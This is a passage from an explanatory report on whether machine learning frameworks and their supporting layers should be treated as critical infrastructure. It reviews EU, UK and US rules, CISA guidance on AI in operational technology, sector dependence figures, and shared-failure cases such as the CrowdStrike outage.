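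| AI Act, critical infrastructure category | AI systems with a direct safety function at designated operators | Frameworks, and most forecasting and optimisation systems |
| Britain's 2024 designation | Data centres and the cloud operators that use them | Frameworks and serving software |

The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a law on network and information security, lists 11 "sectors of high criticality", including energy, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. A second list adds seven more, such as food and postal services. Both lists cover types of organisation, not individual programs. The first includes companies that run name servers for others, for example, but not BIND, a program they may use to do so. TensorFlow's absence is therefore no evidence that lawmakers thought it unimportant. Banks and power companies still have to manage the risks of the software they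 use.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software, but its effect on an open-source project depends on whether the project's makers earn money from it. According to the European Union's explanation of the Act, software that its makers do not monetise is not a commercial product, even if large companies help pay for its development. An organisation that supports such a project over the long term counts as a "steward" and has lighter duties.

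PyTorch's foundation appears to be a steward. LiteLLM's developers sell an enterprise licence, so they probably have a manufacturer's full duties for at least the version it covers. TensorFlow is harder to classify, because Google gives it away but also sells cloud services on which people run it. A company that builds PyTorch into a commercial product is responsible for checking it, regardless of the foundation's duties.

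The Act also has lists of "important" and "critical" products, which face stricter checks. The "important" list includes operating systems and the programs that run containers and virtual machines. The "critical" list is very short and covers hardware such as smartcards and gateways for smart electricity meters. Neither list includes frameworks or serving software. The Act excludes medical devices, vehicles and certified aviation products because they have their own safety laws, so it doesn't cover some of the uses where a faulty model could do the most harm.

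A provision for a "Union dependency assessment" could eventually help show how much Europe relies on particular frameworks. National authorities can ask manufacturers for lists of the components in their products and combine the results anonymously.

### Safety components under the AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to regulating machine learning as part of critical infrastructure. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components used to run utilities (electricity, gas, heating and water), road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, set out how the Commission interprets this category.

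McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under this interpretation a system is high-risk in this category only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a government has designated its operator as a critical entity. Systems that only improve efficiency or only provide cybersecurity do not qualify.

The European Commission's examples for electricity show how fine the distinctions can be. Suppose a designated grid operator runs three models on one PyTorch installation:

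- **Monitoring critical functions:** The model looks for anomalies that matter to the distribution of power, the stability of the grid or shutdown procedures. It is high-risk.
- **Forecasting imbalances:** The model predicts differences between supply and demand, for instance every 15 minutes, under a person's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and electricity traders and affect the grid's stability. But it does not classify the model as high-risk, because the link to harm is indirect.
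- **Watching for intruders:** The model analyses traffic on the operator's communication networks. It is not high-risk, because its only purpose is cybersecurity.

A flaw in PyTorch could stop all three models at once, but only the first has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements apply to the finished AI system, so they affect PyTorch only through the company that builds the model into a product.

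They also do not apply yet. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this category. Lawmakers postponed the date partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. An operator that installs a safety system in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

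### Britain's data centres

Britain made data centres part of its Critical National Infrastructure on 12 September 2024, the first such designation in almost a decade. According to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the designation covers the buildings and the cloud operators that use them, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The benefits include a team of officials to monitor threats, priority access to the security agencies, and help from the emergency services during an incident.

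This is the strongest official recognition of the layer beneath the machine learning stack, but it is not a judgement about machine learning. The government cited health records, financial data and ordinary services such as photo storage, most of which would need data centres even if nobody ran a model in them. A team that can send engineers or police to a damaged data centre also can't do much about a memory error in a GPU driver.

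### Systems that advise and systems that act

Whether an essential service would fail without a model depends mainly on what the model is allowed to do. The service can usually continue, at least for a while, without a model that only advises an engineer, but it may be interrupted immediately if a model that operates a valve or a switch fails.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries, describes both kinds of use. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, generators and traffic signals. The guidance sorts possible uses of AI by their distance from that equipment. The last column below is an inference from those uses.

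| Level | Uses of AI | Likely effect if the model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and motors | Supplying data to models elsewhere | None on the equipment |
| Local controllers | Spotting unusual readings, balancing loads, keeping equipment in a safe state | Possible interruption unless ordinary controls take over |
| Supervision of one process | Warning operators about early signs of a fault | Operators lose a warning |
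| Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions | Planning gets worse |
| Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing data, detecting attacks | Office work slows, and some attacks may go unnoticed |

Most of these uses are advisory. The main exception is the local controller, a small computer that directly operates equipment. CISA reports that some modern controllers already run small, pre-trained models. But the table mixes established and potential uses and gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how many power stations or waterworks have such controllers.

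The table also doesn't identify the software that runs the models. It distinguishes only between predictive models, typically used near the equipment, and language models, typically used in the office. TensorFlow Lite would suit a controller, but a manufacturer could use another library or write its own code. A controller that runs only its manufacturer's model would be protected from malicious files like the looping TensorFlow Lite graph, as long as nobody could replace the model.

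CISA's predictive maintenance example illustrates an advisory system. A fictional company wants to reduce downtime by 25% by using a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If the framework crashed, the generator would keep running, and the company would go back to its old maintenance schedule. If the model made wrong predictions, the company might replace parts too early or miss a fault. An attacker who wanted to cause a power cut would need another way to reach the generator's controls.

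### Health care, finance and telecommunications

In health care, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI by 2025, most of them for radiology. Many help doctors read scans or decide which to read first. If such a device failed, doctors could normally read the scans without it, but this might cause dangerous delays if the hospital had reduced its staff because of the device. The number of authorised devices is also a poor measure of dependence, because it doesn't show how many hospitals use each one.

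Finance has better figures. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of respondents already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The firms rated 16% of their uses as highly important to the business and 62% as low in importance.

These figures show widespread use but much less dependence. Failures could still cause serious problems, because even a small share of uses may include important ones. A bank that could no longer check payments for fraud, for example, would have to either block legitimate payments or let some fraudulent ones through. The survey is two years old, and firms probably use AI for more tasks now.

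For telecommunications, the Commission's draft mentions AI systems that predict network load, adapt the network to customers' needs and sort fault reports. It describes them as improving service quality and gives them no direct safety function. These are examples for a legal classification, though, so they don't show how common such systems are or how well a phone company could manage without them.

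### Fallbacks and lost skills

Fallbacks are the main reason an essential service can use a model without depending on it. CISA tells operators to make sure any process that uses AI can return to ordinary automation or manual control. It also advises them to decide in advance how poorly a model can perform before the system switches back. People should stay involved in important decisions, because a system that controls equipment directly can make a problem worse before anyone notices.

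The advice is stricter for language models. CISA and its partners write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. An operator who follows this advice could still control the plant if every copy of vLLM failed.

But the guidance is voluntary, and a fallback can get worse even if the software doesn't change. CISA warns that staff may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They may also stop looking for faults that the model is supposed to find. A waterworks might install a model as an extra check, cut back on inspections after two good years, and discover during an outage that nobody remembers how to do them. The model would then be essential, even though its official role was still advisory.

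Some suppliers make this harder to manage by building AI into their equipment. CISA reports that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. It recommends that operators ask for a list of the equipment's software components, find out whether it can run without the supplier's cloud, and keep the ability to turn off AI features. An operator who doesn't know that a controller contains a framework can't check whether a new vulnerability affects it.

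### Could one flaw disable many services?

One software fault can interrupt essential services, as a failure in July 2024 showed. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Its software, which ran inside the Windows kernel, tried to read a 21st value from an array of 20 and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected 8.5 million computers. According to the UK government, the incident disrupted 60% of general medical practices, which had trouble with appointments, prescriptions and health records.

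No attacker was involved, and the mistake was the same basic type as many in TensorFlow's advisories. It did so much damage because CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, updated itself within minutes, and was used by many essential services. Parts of the machine learning stack share some of these properties.

| Shared component | How a failure could spread | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
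| PyTorch | Many models and serving programs rely on it | Copies run different versions, and many are hard for outsiders to reach |
| Nvidia's drivers and Container Toolkit | They have far-reaching access to most machines that run large models | Attackers usually need to run code or supply a container first, and owners choose when to update |
| Python's package repository | Automated systems may install a malicious version within minutes | Some companies fix their package versions or delay updates |
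| Large cloud platforms | Many services share the same data centres and control software | Platforms have separate regions, but many customers use only one |

Use has become more concentrated on PyTorch as TensorFlow's share has fallen. Hugging Face's Transformers library used to support both, but its developers dropped TensorFlow in version 5. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of flagged models, only 20 of the 553 cases of unsafe loading involved Keras or TensorFlow. This is only a rough indication of market share, because the study looked for models with risky formats, and PyTorch's usual format is one of them. It is also weak evidence about older systems in factories and phones, where TensorFlow may still be common.

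Nvidia supplies most of the GPUs used for large models, so its driver is probably harder to avoid than any framework. Cloud supply is also concentrated. In the British survey, the three most common cloud suppliers made up 73% of all the cloud suppliers that firms named, compared with 44% for the three most common model suppliers. A bank that replaces one AI application with another may therefore still depend on the same data centres.

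On 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that manages addresses for one of Amazon's cloud databases disrupted banks, government websites and many other services for hours. But neither that outage nor CrowdStrike's began in machine learning software. They are good evidence that shared software can fail on a large scale, and weaker evidence that PyTorch would fail in the same way.

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 is more relevant, but the attackers built their malware to steal keys and spread, not to shut anything down. The attacks on Langflow, Ray and LiteLLM described earlier gave attackers credentials and computing power, and none of those accounts includes a power cut or a closed hospital. Such disruptions may still have happened, because operators don't always publish the cause of an outage, and an engineer who restarts a crashed model may never trace the crash to a flaw in the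 framework.

### How isolation and replacement reduce the damage

A flaw has to meet several conditions to stop an essential service. Suppose 1,000 services run models on the same framework. Half have the affected version, an attacker can reach the flaw in a tenth of those, and a fifth of the services that the attacker reaches can't continue without the model:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10 services

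The figures are invented, but they show why the number of users alone is a poor guide. A malicious update is more dangerous than an ordinary flaw because the attacker doesn't have to find a way to reach each service. If half of the services install the update, 100 stop instead of 10. The calculation treats the conditions as independent, which is too optimistic, because an operator who neglects updates may also have left the server open to the internet and never tested a fallback.

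Isolation reduces the share of services that an attacker can reach. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving that system a permanent connection back in. Under this arrangement, an attacker who takes over a maintenance model can read the data and send false recommendations, but can't use the model's server to operate pumps. Isolation works much less well for a model inside a controller, which has to be connected to the equipment.

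Operators can also replace some components, though rarely fast enough to help during an outage. A company could move from vLLM to SGLang, another serving program, in days or weeks, since both can run many of the same models. Moving a model from TensorFlow to PyTorch takes longer, because engineers have to check that it still gives the same answers, and a medical device may need a new review. Replacing Nvidia's GPUs could take months or years. A hospital whose system has just failed needs a fallback procedure that works within minutes, and having one matters more than the number of competing frameworks.

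Even a second supplier may not help if both products have the same flaw. Developers of model-serving programs copied unsafe messaging code from one another, so if a company kept SGLang as a backup for vLLM, one attack might have worked on both.

### Should governments call it critical infrastructure?

Supporters of a broad label can argue that the public benefits when governments treat shared technology as a common concern. British ministers made this argument for data centres, and Bruce Owen of Equinix, a company that runs them, compared digital infrastructure to water, gas and electricity. Equinix benefits from the critical infrastructure designation, but the comparison is reasonable for the buildings and networks on which so many services run. Wiz called the flaw in the Container Toolkit, which is software further up the stack, a "systemic risk", but did not show that hospitals or power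 companies would stop working.

The best argument for giving the software special treatment is that its users can't protect themselves efficiently one at a time. If 1,000 hospitals and power companies use PyTorch, European law may require each one to consider the risk. But none is likely to pay for a full review of PyTorch's code, because the other 999 would get the benefit for free. OpenSSL was in this position before Heartbleed, with many users and almost no funding. Governments could pay for a review of shared components before an accident forces them to.

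Auburn University (2025) takes the opposing view of the label in general, arguing in an April issue brief that the United States has broadened it over the past thirty years and so made it less useful for setting priorities. If almost everything is critical, the label gives officials no reason to protect one thing before another. Sonatype objects similarly to NIST's definition of critical software. Applying the label to the whole machine learning stack would put a GPU driver in a shared hospital system in the same class as an operator that crashes on a student's laptop.

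Calling a framework critical infrastructure would also leave it unclear who has to do what. The owner of a power station can install a fence, train staff and keep a spare transformer, but PyTorch's developers can't decide whether a waterworks connects a model to its pumps or keeps enough people to run them by hand. Laws that regulate operators, such as NIS2, put those duties on someone who can carry them out. They do less to protect the shared code, but governments can fund reviews and require faster repairs without classifying frameworks as critical infrastructure.

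Auburn University's objection is persuasive for frameworks as they are used now. None of the American, European and British measures described here designates TensorFlow, PyTorch or vLLM as critical infrastructure, and the known uses in essential services are mostly advisory or have a fallback. Some installations may be essential, especially where a model controls equipment directly, but there are no good figures on how many of these exist or which frameworks they use.

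The evidence for the danger of a shared failure is much stronger. The LiteLLM compromise and the Container Toolkit flaw show that one weakness can expose many organisations at once, and CrowdStrike's update shows how quickly this can affect the public if those organisations include hospitals. This is a reason to protect the components with the most access and the fastest distribution. The case for protecting GPU drivers, container tools and package repositories is stronger than the case for protecting TensorFlow, even though TensorFlow has hundreds of vulnerability records.
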